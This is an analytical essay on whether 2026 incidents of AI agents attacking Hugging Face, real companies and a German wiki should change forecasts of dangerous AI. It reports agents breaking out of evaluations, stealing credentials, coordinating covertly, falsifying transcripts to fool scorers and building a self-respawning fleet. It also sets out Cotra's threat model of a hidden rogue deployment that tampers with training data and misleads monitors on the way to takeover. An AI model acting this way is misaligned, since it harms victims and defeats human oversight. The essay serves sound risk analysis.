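| OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, July 2026 | Research model (about 95% of the agents involved), GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Unauthorised communication; attack on Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents communicating and 700 attacking, out of tens of thousands | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories copied; credentials and some internal data taken |
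| Anthropic's hacking evaluations, January to July 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, research model | Breaking into real organisations' systems | 6 of 141,006 runs in the first search; 1 more found later | Live data and credentials taken; malicious package run on 15 systems |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Attempts to plant malicious code and deceive real people | 17 actions in 9 of 43 runs | None found |
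| Same exercise | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned actions on the live internet | 2 actions in 1 of 35 runs | None found |
| OpenAI's published cases, January to October 2026 | Several OpenAI models | Bypassing access controls, unauthorised payment, fraudulent reports | 19 cases; number of runs unknown | Includes hospital data taken from a government website and money spent from a wallet without permission |
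| German-language coding wiki, from May 2026 | OpenAI agents | Unauthorised edits | More than 15,000 edits; number of runs unknown | Disruption of a public website |

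## The case that the evidence should shorten timelines

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff members who investigated the Hugging Face incident, wrote on 28 August 2026 that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was measuring from the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which one agent typically altered a test or looked up an answer. In *Import AI 471* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes Cotra's view that the incident was far more severe than expected, both in the agents' motives and in what they achieved.

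*Alone again* quotes the first version of Cotra's post, which went directly from the 50% figure to an expectation of "extremely rapid advances in capabilities over the next six months". Some readers took this as a forecast that AI would take over within six months. Cotra expanded the passage two days later. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reproduces the longer version, which describes a sequence of steps and gives a date only for the first.

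### From a rogue deployment to a takeover

The sequence starts with another jump in agents' inclinations, like the last one. Agents would cooperate more closely and in larger numbers, pursue more ambitious misaligned goals for longer, and deceive more. They might try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running without the company's authorisation or knowledge.

Cotra explained why agents might want a rogue deployment in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. The agents in July each had a fixed budget. Extra agents with no budget limit and no monitoring could have researched cheating methods for all the others. Cotra thinks that if one agent had found an easy way to launch new agents, it would probably have posted the method on the message board and a rogue deployment would have followed. On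 this account, wanting to pass an impossible test is enough to motivate a rogue deployment, even if the agents don't want power for its own sake.

Even ten thousand rogue agents might use too little of a company's computing power for anyone to notice. AI companies now train new models every few weeks, and the rogue agents could recruit each one by sending it instructions or, with deeper access, by tampering with its training data. The newer models would be better at hiding the rogue agents and running more of them. Meanwhile, the company would voluntarily hand more and more of its research to AI systems, until the rogue agents in effect controlled both the company and the development of its future models. If governments and militaries depended on those models by then, the agents could seize physical power.

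People might miss all of this for a long time. Cotra and the other investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the July incident. A rogue deployment could slip misleading instructions to a model doing such work, and the resulting errors would look like the careless mistakes AI models ordinarily make.

### What will happen by the end of February

Cotra wrote of "continuing" to expect very rapid progress in capabilities, so that expectation predates the incident. Cotra also wrote that in six months agents would "likely be capable" of a covert, persistent rogue deployment. The incident changed Cotra's opinion of what agents would do with their abilities. The argument therefore gives forecasters little reason to change their estimates of when agents will have dangerous capabilities, but it is a reason to expect danger sooner, because agents now look much more likely to use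 a skill that Cotra already expected them to acquire.

The forecast also depends on how well companies defend themselves. Cotra told Patel that a rogue deployment might already be possible and, if not, was quite likely to become so within six months unless security improved dramatically. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with the companies' participation. It found before the incident that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). Cotra's forecast goes further because it concerns a covert and persistent deployment, which would have to survive while people were looking for it.

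The July agents may have been close to that. On Hugging Face's servers they built what the company's technical report calls a "self-respawning fleet". It would have survived if staff had deleted only individual processes. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest, and nobody knows why.

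Patel, quoted in Platformer, thinks the public evidence suggests that agents had enough access inside OpenAI to set up a lasting deployment there after 12 July. Patel doubts that they did, "because we'd see the fires from space by now". If Cotra is right, the absence of visible damage is a weak reason for doubt, because a successful rogue deployment would try to avoid causing any.

The six-month period in Cotra's forecast ends in late February 2027. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a covert, persistent rogue deployment at an AI company. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence against the forecast, because such a deployment would be hard to find and agents could have the ability Cotra predicted without using it. A better test would be to repeat METR's study inside the companies and assess whether their agents could now keep a rogue deployment hidden.

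### How far is halfway?

Cotra offered the 50% figure as a feeling, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Measuring how far along we are requires a starting point, an endpoint and a scale. The number of agents working together, for example, went from one in a typical reward hack to about 1,200 in July. If each additional agent counts equally, July was more than halfway only if a takeover needs fewer than about 2,400 agents. If each doubling counts equally, the limit is 1,200 squared, or about 1.44 million agents. The incident gives no reason to prefer either scale. Cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness have no natural units, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

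The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra compared the incident with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, but companies have since found older cases. Anthropic, for example, discovered in its records that one of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems in January 2026. Some of the apparent jump between February and July therefore comes from companies looking for and disclosing more cases.

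Even if July was halfway, the second half could be much harder. The agents worked for days without any determined human opposition. A takeover would have to succeed against people who knew something was wrong and were trying to stop it.

Cotra's argument works without the fraction, though. It requires only that one more change of about the same size would make agents try to establish a rogue deployment at a time when they could succeed. That is still a judgement, but a forecaster can check it by looking in later incidents for agents that try to launch other agents, hide from staff, or carry a project over from one model to the next.

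The later steps have a different weakness because controlling an AI company is far from controlling a country. The company needs electricity, chips and buildings, and a government that discovered what had happened could cut off all of them. Cotra's sequence avoids this problem by assuming that governments and militaries already depend on the company's models, but it gives no date for that. In the interview, Cotra describes AI generals, drone armies and robot factory workers as things that countries will "eventually" need to stay competitive. Patel has very broad timelines for widespread robotics and mentions both the later 2030s and the 2040s as possibilities. The agents would have to stay hidden or be impossible to remove until then.

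Cotra attaches no probabilities to these steps, though the chance of a takeover depends heavily on them. Suppose four things must happen after the rogue deployment begins: it absorbs later models, it gains control of the company, governments come to depend on that company, and the agents turn this dependence into physical power. If each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, a rogue deployment has a 24% chance of leading to a takeover. Cotra concedes that a slower process would give people more chances to notice, but doubts that the agents would be caught if it took twice as long.

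This reply has some merit, because agents that had already hidden through several generations of models would probably have become better at hiding. If removing an established deployment turned out to be nearly impossible, the point of no return that Kokotajlo describes could come years before the agents had any physical power. A forecaster could then reject Cotra's account of how things end and still treat the date of the first step as the one that matters.

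### Weaker systems may already be dangerous

The danger date can also move earlier without any further jump. A forecaster who expected dangerous AI in 2030 may have assumed that weaker systems would be harmless because they would have no reason to do anything drastic. If that assumption is wrong, systems that exist now may be dangerous. In the earlier notation, q has gone up or the dangerous level D has come down.

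Patel describes having made such an assumption. Stories about misaligned AI had seemed silly to Patel, since an agent facing an impossible test could accept a slightly lower score instead of doing something that would be a felony for a human. Patel now thinks this overlooked how heavily the agents had been trained to score well, often on tasks where cheating was the only way to succeed. Patel became much more worried, but still thinks superintelligence is perhaps five to ten years away.

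The most reassuring fact about the July agents is that they hardly thought about people at all. They put their effort into deceiving an automated scorer because they had read a paper that described one. Cotra thinks that if they had instead read that people would check their transcripts, as people at METR do, they would probably have started equally ambitious projects to fool those people. They could have read the staff's Slack messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, kept their network traffic low, and interfered with monitoring tools.

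None of this is obviously harder than what the agents actually did. Some of them rigged their answer files to report back to the message board when the scorer opened them. Others rewrote impossible tasks to make them solvable and tried to get OpenAI's systems to load the altered versions. They didn't succeed in the period the investigators studied, but agents running on a different model later did. Cotra said that deceiving people as well would not "necessarily need more capabilities".

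AI agents are also more likely than people to have the same bad tendencies. Human conspirators have to worry that a colleague will object or report them, but the July agents were mostly copies of one model in nearly identical circumstances, which in Patel's view makes them "like one guy, really". If one copy would join an attack, most of the others probably would too, including any that the company had trusted with more access.

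These agents were doing a hacking exercise, but that may not explain their behaviour. OpenAI has also described an agent that broke out of its environment and cheated on a biology task in which a necessary tool was missing. Cotra concludes that the impossibility of the task mattered more than its subject, but acknowledges that the investigators could not test this.

The main difficulty with the argument is that OpenAI has locked the research model away, so nobody can run it again and tell it that people will be reading its transcripts. Cotra thinks the agents' indifference to people depended on the situation and could easily have been different, but the evidence is mixed. When agents gained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July, they acted so conspicuously that they set off the security alert and were quickly shut down. Planning against a scorer with a published procedure is also easier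 than planning against people, who change their procedures when something looks odd.

Forecasters who bring forward their estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive because of models' bad propensities may later have to push it back. Companies rarely lose a capability once they have it, but they can retrain a model, remove impossible tasks and switch on monitoring. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, two newer models were much less willing than Claude Mythos 5 to do something severely harmful. A forecaster who uses the July agents to set a date therefore assumes that later models will have propensities about as bad, or that companies will leave them about as much room to act.

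Cotra suggests ways to make them better, such as removing the training tasks that reward cheating instead of adding penalties for it, but doesn't expect such measures to be enough. If a company discards every model that it catches misbehaving and tries a slightly different training method each time, it may eventually settle on a method whose failures it cannot see. The measured rate of misbehaviour would fall whether the failures were fixed or only hidden. That makes it hard to know when the danger date has really moved later. This is a good reason to be cautious about moving it later, but it doesn't show that the date should have moved earlier in the first place.

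### Is the world ahead of *AI 2027*?

One can also argue for earlier dates by comparing events with a detailed scenario written in advance. In the January 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, the safety team at the fictional company OpenBrain studies its newest model, Agent-2. The team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection, and pursue other goals from there. The chapter adds that this shows only what the model can do, not whether it would "want" to.

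In July 2026, about six months before that chapter is set, real agents hacked into an AI company's servers on their own initiative and built a system for staying there. Agent-2 had only shown in tests that it might be able to do this. Some readers of the scenario have concluded that real events are ahead of its schedule, and that the events of the later chapters, which end in superintelligence, should also come sooner.

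The match isn't exact, because no public account shows that the July agents copied their own model out of OpenAI, and Hugging Face had locked them out within days. But the claim that the dangers are arriving early predates the incident. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that compares 53 of the scenario's predictions with events, reported in April 2026 that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The scenario had predicted this for Agent-2 in early 2027.

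Finding software flaws is a capability, however, so this example shows one capability arriving before others, not a risk arriving before its cause. The tracker's totals don't show much of a lead either. It lists 3 predictions as ahead of schedule, 4 as behind, 14 as confirmed, 10 as on track, 13 as just emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace by August at roughly 70–90%, still behind the scenario. One of the measures furthest behind was how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because AI Futures Project now thinks it overestimated the speed-up at the beginning. This matters for the argument because, in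 the scenario, AI systems get from Agent-2 to superintelligence by doing AI research, and a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't make that research go faster.

A single early event should not change the scenario's overall grade by much. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before its January 2027 chapter, and the attack on Hugging Face came after 15 months. If the attack is treated as equivalent to the event in that chapter, that prediction ran at 1.4 times the scenario's pace. If fifteen other predictions averaged 0.75, adding this one would raise the average to only 0.79. Counting only the events that came early would make the world seem ahead of almost any scenario.

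Weak security may also explain why the break-in came early. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is protected against insiders and leading criminal hackers by mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic deserves that rating, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents, though they may protect the models themselves better. If real companies are less secure than the scenario assumed, agents weaker than Agent-2 can cause the same kind of trouble. The early break-in would then be a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner, as in the previous argument, but only weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

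### Paul Christiano's change of mind

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says Christiano has long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* nevertheless warns of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

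Christiano based this belief on the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. The first reason concerns the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate this research fully within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, the automated researchers could keep improving themselves. Within six months they might make more algorithmic progress than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano believes this would produce superintelligent systems, but he calls the evidence for such a strong feedback loop "very uncertain".

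Christiano mentions recent incidents only under the second reason. Companies train agents to collect as much reward as they can, and researchers have long suspected that this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they did. Christiano writes that the public evidence suggests this is "not just a theoretical possibility". So Christiano, like Cotra, treats misbehaviour as evidence about motives and bases the dates on how quickly AI research might be automated. The statement's brief remark about incidents would give someone who expected that automation to take decades no reason to change their mind.

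Christiano puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and presents these as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. If the first year passes safely, the figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the following two years. The statement gives no earlier estimate, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the incidents. The figures are compatible with Cotra's "more than 50% of the way", since agents could be more than halfway to a takeover and still be unlikely to complete it.

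## The case that it reveals existing risk without moving dates

Cotra and Christiano both take the incidents as evidence about what agents are inclined to do, and both base their estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive on something else. Some people would draw no further conclusion from the incidents. On their view, the break-ins revealed a risk that already existed, which is a good reason to take precautions but doesn't help predict that date.

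Supporters of this view argue that a tendency to cheat is not evidence of when stronger models will arrive. They add that informed people already expected the behaviour, and that reports surged in 2026 partly because people had started looking for it.

### A tendency to cheat is not a date

Forecasters estimate the capability date from factors such as the growth of time horizons, the supply of computing power and the share of AI research that AI can do. These estimates don't depend on whether a model cheats. If OpenAI's research model had given up on every impossible task instead of cheating, it would have been just as good at hacking, and its successor would have been expected on the same date.

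Anthropic's cases fit this argument well. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had got into real companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had not found or used any complex vulnerability. Anyone who already knew Claude's scores on hacking tests learnt nothing new about its skill. OpenAI's agents are a harder case, because they exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package-storage software they shared. But by April it was publicly known that Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of such flaws.

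The argument that this evidence only reveals existing risk justifies leaving the capability date unchanged, but not the danger date. Suppose the risk by a given year is q × F, where F is the probability that sufficiently capable AI exists by then and q is the probability that such AI would be dangerous. Learning that agents will attack real companies raises q, which brings the danger date forward even if F stays the same. Anyone who wants to keep the danger date unchanged too must argue that their q was already high because they expected this behavior.

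### "Priced-in facts"

Investors call news "priced in" when the share price already reflects it, so the announcement doesn't move the price. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* (July 2026) applies the term to the attack. AI systems had been finding strange ways to cheat on benchmarks for years, and they had recently come to match or beat the best human hackers. Alexander called the attack "just a natural outgrowth of those two priced-in facts".

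Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security incident to affect him "viscerally" and that the company had paused training. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Alexander could not see why anyone who had read the literature on AI risk would be surprised by "the world's most predictable thing", and found it hard "to inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this".

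Alexander does allow a small update, because it had been barely plausible that AI would never go rogue and hack people, and the incident ruled that out. Alexander would judge how bad such hacking could become from general knowledge about hacking and AI progress rather than from one case. Light rain at the edge of a hurricane confirms that the hurricane has come, but it's a poor guide to conditions at the centre. Alexander also didn't think the incident had settled any date, and *The Hugging Face Incident* leaves open how long it will be before an AI has both the ability and the motive to escape its servers and evade human control.

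There is a way to check whether somebody had really priced the incident in. Since P(M | S) can't exceed 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | M) = P(M | S) P(S) / P(M) ≤ P(S) / P(M).

Suppose a forecaster put 30% on short timelines before the incident. If they had given the incident a 90% chance of happening, Bayes' rule lets them raise their estimate to at most 33% after it happens. If they had given it a 50% chance, the limit is 60%, and at 30% or less there is no limit. A forecaster who says they had already accounted for the incident is therefore making a claim about P(M), the probability they gave it, and other people can check that claim if the forecaster wrote the number down beforehand.

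### Who predicted what

The prediction is much older than language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would not need to hate anyone to do these things, because they all help it win at chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. In the best-known example, an AI told to make paperclips converts the whole world into them.

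These predictions came without dates, and many people thought they were obsolete once language models arrived. As Alexander summarises the objection, a language model only predicts the next piece of text, which in practice means imitating people, so a model told to imitate a nice person will be nice. *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write, argued in 2025 that this reprieve was temporary because companies wanted agents and would add training on tasks such as coding and hacking. That training would give models goals based on succeeding at the tasks, and the paperclip problem would return.

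A small example appeared the same year, seventeen years after Omohundro's imaginary chess robot. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had OpenAI's o1-preview play against the chess engine Stockfish. According to the consultancy Forrester, the model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and altered system files until its opponent resigned.

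Developers have also published risk estimates. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, though the company did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. The break-ins don't refute either judgement, because they were not catastrophes. Anthropic had described the model's willingness to take such actions about three months before it announced the break-ins that resulted.

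The record of predictions is good on the kind of behaviour and its cause, but weaker on timing. The passages of *AI 2027* that Alexander cites concern Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher in the chapter for September 2027. A forecaster who relied on them would have expected trouble from a much more capable system, and more than a year later than it came. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate gave probabilities, but for systems that do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The formula requires the probability of something like the July attack happening by the middle of 2026, and none of these sources gives it.

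### When it began and when people found out

The public learnt about most of these incidents long after they began.

| Case | Began (2026) | Who noticed, and when | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | September |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Messages between agents in OpenAI's training | May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | August |
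| RubyGems | About May | Unknown | September |
| German wiki | May | A moderator, 2 June, as spam | 4 September |
| Hugging Face attack | July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |

The attack on Hugging Face was among the last of these to begin and the first to become public. OpenAI's technical report traces the attack's origins to 8 May, when an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without internet access. It tried to break out through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later another agent, missing a file of protein data, left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, an agent used a login token that somebody had left exposed to look for the same file on Hugging Face. Two months before the attack, agents were already responding to impossible tasks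 by leaving each other messages and using other people's Hugging Face credentials.

According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents posted lists of links on the German wiki on 24 May, and a moderator removed them on 2 June. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning ZZZ. The activity stopped on 22 June, and Willison presumes this was because OpenAI shut the agents down. The public learned of it only in September, after two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. A week later, 80,000 Hours reports, OpenAI confirmed that the software service RubyGems had been attacked two months before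 Hugging Face, but said the agents involved had carried out only "benign tasks".

Delays like these can make a steady rate of incidents look like a sudden surge. Suppose agents cause three serious incidents a month from January, but companies only start looking in July and then find two thirds of all incidents, including earlier ones. The public would hear of none for six months, fourteen in July and two a month after that, even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

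Something like this did happen at Anthropic. The company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The January case turned up only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how, once the wiki was in the news, volunteers also kept finding more sites that agents had used.

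Public databases can make the dates of incidents less reliable. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with two entries for the wiki, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026). Their AI-written summaries put the start in spring 2024 and May 2023. A forecaster who plotted a trend from those summaries would count two incidents and place both before 2026.

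More searching doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic's second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first and found no further case as severe, so the company's records probably don't contain many undiscovered break-ins. The cases also cluster in time when we date them by onset. Most of the incidents OpenAI has published happened in May or June 2026, and the earliest break-in in the table is Anthropic's from January. If agents had been behaving this way at a constant rate, old records should contain similar cases from 2025.

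Companies may not have searched that far back, earlier agents may have had fewer chances to misbehave, or the behaviour may really have become more common. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to apply the same search to every period and count incidents per run by the date they began.

But an early onset also means that weaker models were already doing this. A forecaster who thought it would take a model like Claude Mythos 5 to break into a real company has to account for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 doing so in January. That lowers the estimated level of ability at which trouble starts, which can move the forecast date for dangerous AI earlier.

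### Expected in kind, surprising in scale

Cotra expected agents to misbehave but was still surprised by the incident. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and gone looking for answer keys. Some of the surprise came only from learning facts that OpenAI had barely described, but Cotra also thought the incident was far more severe than any misalignment previously known to the public.

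Alexander judged in July that existing expectations already accounted for the story. At that point, the public knew about an AI that had hacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. In late August, Wijk and colleagues published their account of 1,200 agents, with coordinators assigning work to hundreds of others. Alexander had also asked in July whether a smarter version of the AI would have tried to cover its tracks. The agents had already been falsifying their transcripts to fool the scorer. This might not have shocked Alexander, who had cited evidence of Claude Mythos thinking about how to hide a cheat. Still, his July judgment doesn't show that expectations also accounted for the details published in August.

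Anthropic had expected this kind of behaviour, but not its severity. In September, it wrote that its own incidents were not "categorically new failure modes". It had already seen Claude Fable 5 talk itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview search a computer's running processes for login details. But its pre-release tests had not shown misalignment this severe, and the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences could be.

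Other people had accepted the arguments without quite believing them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organisation who had found the case for extinction risk intellectually convincing in 2022 but did little about it. After the attack, the writer gave more weight to timelines of six months to two years. Alexander finds this sort of update hard to understand. It makes sense as a correction, because the writer's expectations had lagged behind arguments they already accepted, but it gives people whose expectations had kept up no reason to change their timelines.

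Even a surprising event need not move the capability date, because it may have been equally unlikely under short and long timelines. The agents' willingness to cooperate, and to sacrifice their own runs for others, is mostly evidence about q. Cotra was also surprised by what the agents managed to do, which is harder to dismiss because it is evidence of capability. The case for leaving dates unchanged is therefore strongest for a forecaster who already knew how well these models could hack and work together.

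### Changing policy without changing the date

A company can decide which safeguards it needs this month from the current risk, without estimating when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose that isolating an evaluation properly costs $1 million and that a break-in would cost $20 million. A company that puts the chance of a break-in at 1% expects to lose $200,000 and may reasonably skip the isolation. If an incident elsewhere leads it to raise that estimate to 20%, the expected loss becomes $4 million and it should pay for the isolation.

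Much of the response in 2026 dealt with existing risk. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it began its search. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had extended its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn their AI systems off quickly, an ability they need whether superintelligence is due in 2028 or 2040.

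Longer projects do depend on the date, but a revealed risk can make them more urgent even if the date doesn't change. A government that expects a dangerous capability in 2030 and thinks it will need two years to prepare can wait until 2028. If the incidents persuade it that alignment is harder than it had assumed and that preparing will take four years, it has to start in 2026.

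## The case that it shows little about dangerous AI

People who say the incidents revealed an existing risk still treat them as good evidence, but sceptics don't. They object that researchers stage many of the tests, that OpenAI's own mistakes caused the Hugging Face attack, that the model behind most of the attack was unusual, and that the attack did little damage. An objection can weaken the evidence about what agents are inclined to do without weakening the evidence about their skill, so each one needs checking against both.

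### What staged tests can show

In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach language to apes. Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and Terrace at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. After studying videotapes of Nim, he concluded that the chimpanzee had mostly been imitating the teachers or responding to their prompts.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI compare research on ape language with the search for "scheming" in AI systems, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and never developed a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

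In the blackmail tests, the model may simply have been continuing a familiar plot, since language models have learnt from many stories in which a threatened machine fights back. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their sabotage scenario until some models failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that it might be in a test. Calling the result "scheming" also implies that the model has a goal it would pursue elsewhere, which a transcript of one run can't establish. Unless researchers decide beforehand what would count as evidence against scheming, they can interpret almost any transcript as an example of it.

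This objection mainly weakens the tests as evidence of how models tend to behave, because a model that blackmails an executive in an invented company may not do anything similar in a real one. The tests were never strong evidence of dangerous capability either, since writing a threatening email is easy and a simulated company doesn't defend itself.

The agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 may in some sense have been playing the part of a hacker. That would make no difference to the damage, but it would matter for predicting what they will do next. Although nobody was trying to provoke them, OpenAI had given its agents a hacking exercise, and Anthropic's models had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. Both sets of agents might behave better in ordinary office work.

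The warning about anecdotes applies to the unstaged cases too. Some of the most memorable lines from July are about the agents' excitement at finding each other and their wish to help the "collective". But Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents or strengthen the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they worry that the model's summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

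Some of the evidence doesn't depend on interpreting what the agents wrote. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work, and nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones its models had never solved. A forecaster can say, without mentioning scheming, that when these agents couldn't complete a task by permitted means, they became more likely to try forbidden ones as they kept working. Other researchers can test that claim on other models.

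### Was it a publicity stunt?

A few people thought the Hugging Face attack might have been staged. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, criticises the Swedish robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström for suggesting that it might have been a stunt to show how capable OpenAI's models were. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a milder complaint from the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

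Hutchins could be right about the statement even though the attack was real. The claim that OpenAI invented the attack is hard to defend, because Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. By the time OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. That investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Alexander also points out in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a company looking for publicity would hardly invent an incident that made it pause training.

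Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks OpenAI made up the attack, but other sceptics accept all the facts and still don't find them alarming.

### An ordinary security failure

In an interview with Live Science that Haggstrom quotes, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, blames the people who ran the evaluation. Buckley says they rewarded the models for achieving an objective, deliberately relaxed some normal security controls, and underestimated how good a model would be at finding an unexpected way to succeed. Buckley objects to the phrase "rogue AI" because the models "didn't develop their own agenda".

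OpenAI's later account partly supports this. It describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, agents that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew them away from their assigned goals. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers get, including a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run the company checked. The public version's instructions and software could also sharply reduce the rate of attacks.

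Hugging Face may also have been an unusually easy target. Willison (2026) quotes the commentator Martin Alderson, who says the company has an "enormous attack surface" because so many of its services run models and code supplied by other people. An agent that can break in there can't necessarily break into a bank. On 19 July, agents also took control of one of OpenAI's own machines by adapting a published method for exploiting a known flaw in Linux. These facts make the attacks weaker evidence of the agents' capability, but only somewhat, because the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in OpenAI's package-storage software.

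Haggstrom accepts Buckley's facts but argues that they shouldn't reassure anyone. The agents were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test, as Buckley says. But the AI in the paperclip thought experiment never develops its own agenda either, and it destroys the world by pursuing the goal it was given. An AI can therefore be dangerous even if it "didn't go rogue" in this sense.

The agents also broke the rules deliberately. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was told in ExploitGym's instructions which flaw to use and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents discussed this restriction at length and then worked hard to get around it. In July, before this finding, Alexander had thought that ExploitGym forced agents to guess which of several possible solutions the designers wanted.

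Weak isolation let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. In AISI's hacking exercise, by comparison, the testers deliberately gave all seven models an open internet connection. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five didn't misbehave at all. If the open connection were the whole explanation, the rates should have been more alike. Differences in skill or persistence may account for some of the gap, but the models' inclinations probably matter too.

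OpenAI's word "outlier" describes the scale of the July attack better than the behaviour behind it. In one training task, which had nothing to do with hacking, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, gave itself the same control, and changed the time directly. Training rewarded it for this. OpenAI says that it tries to fix faulty tasks but finds it difficult to make every task solvable as intended at the scale of its training runs.

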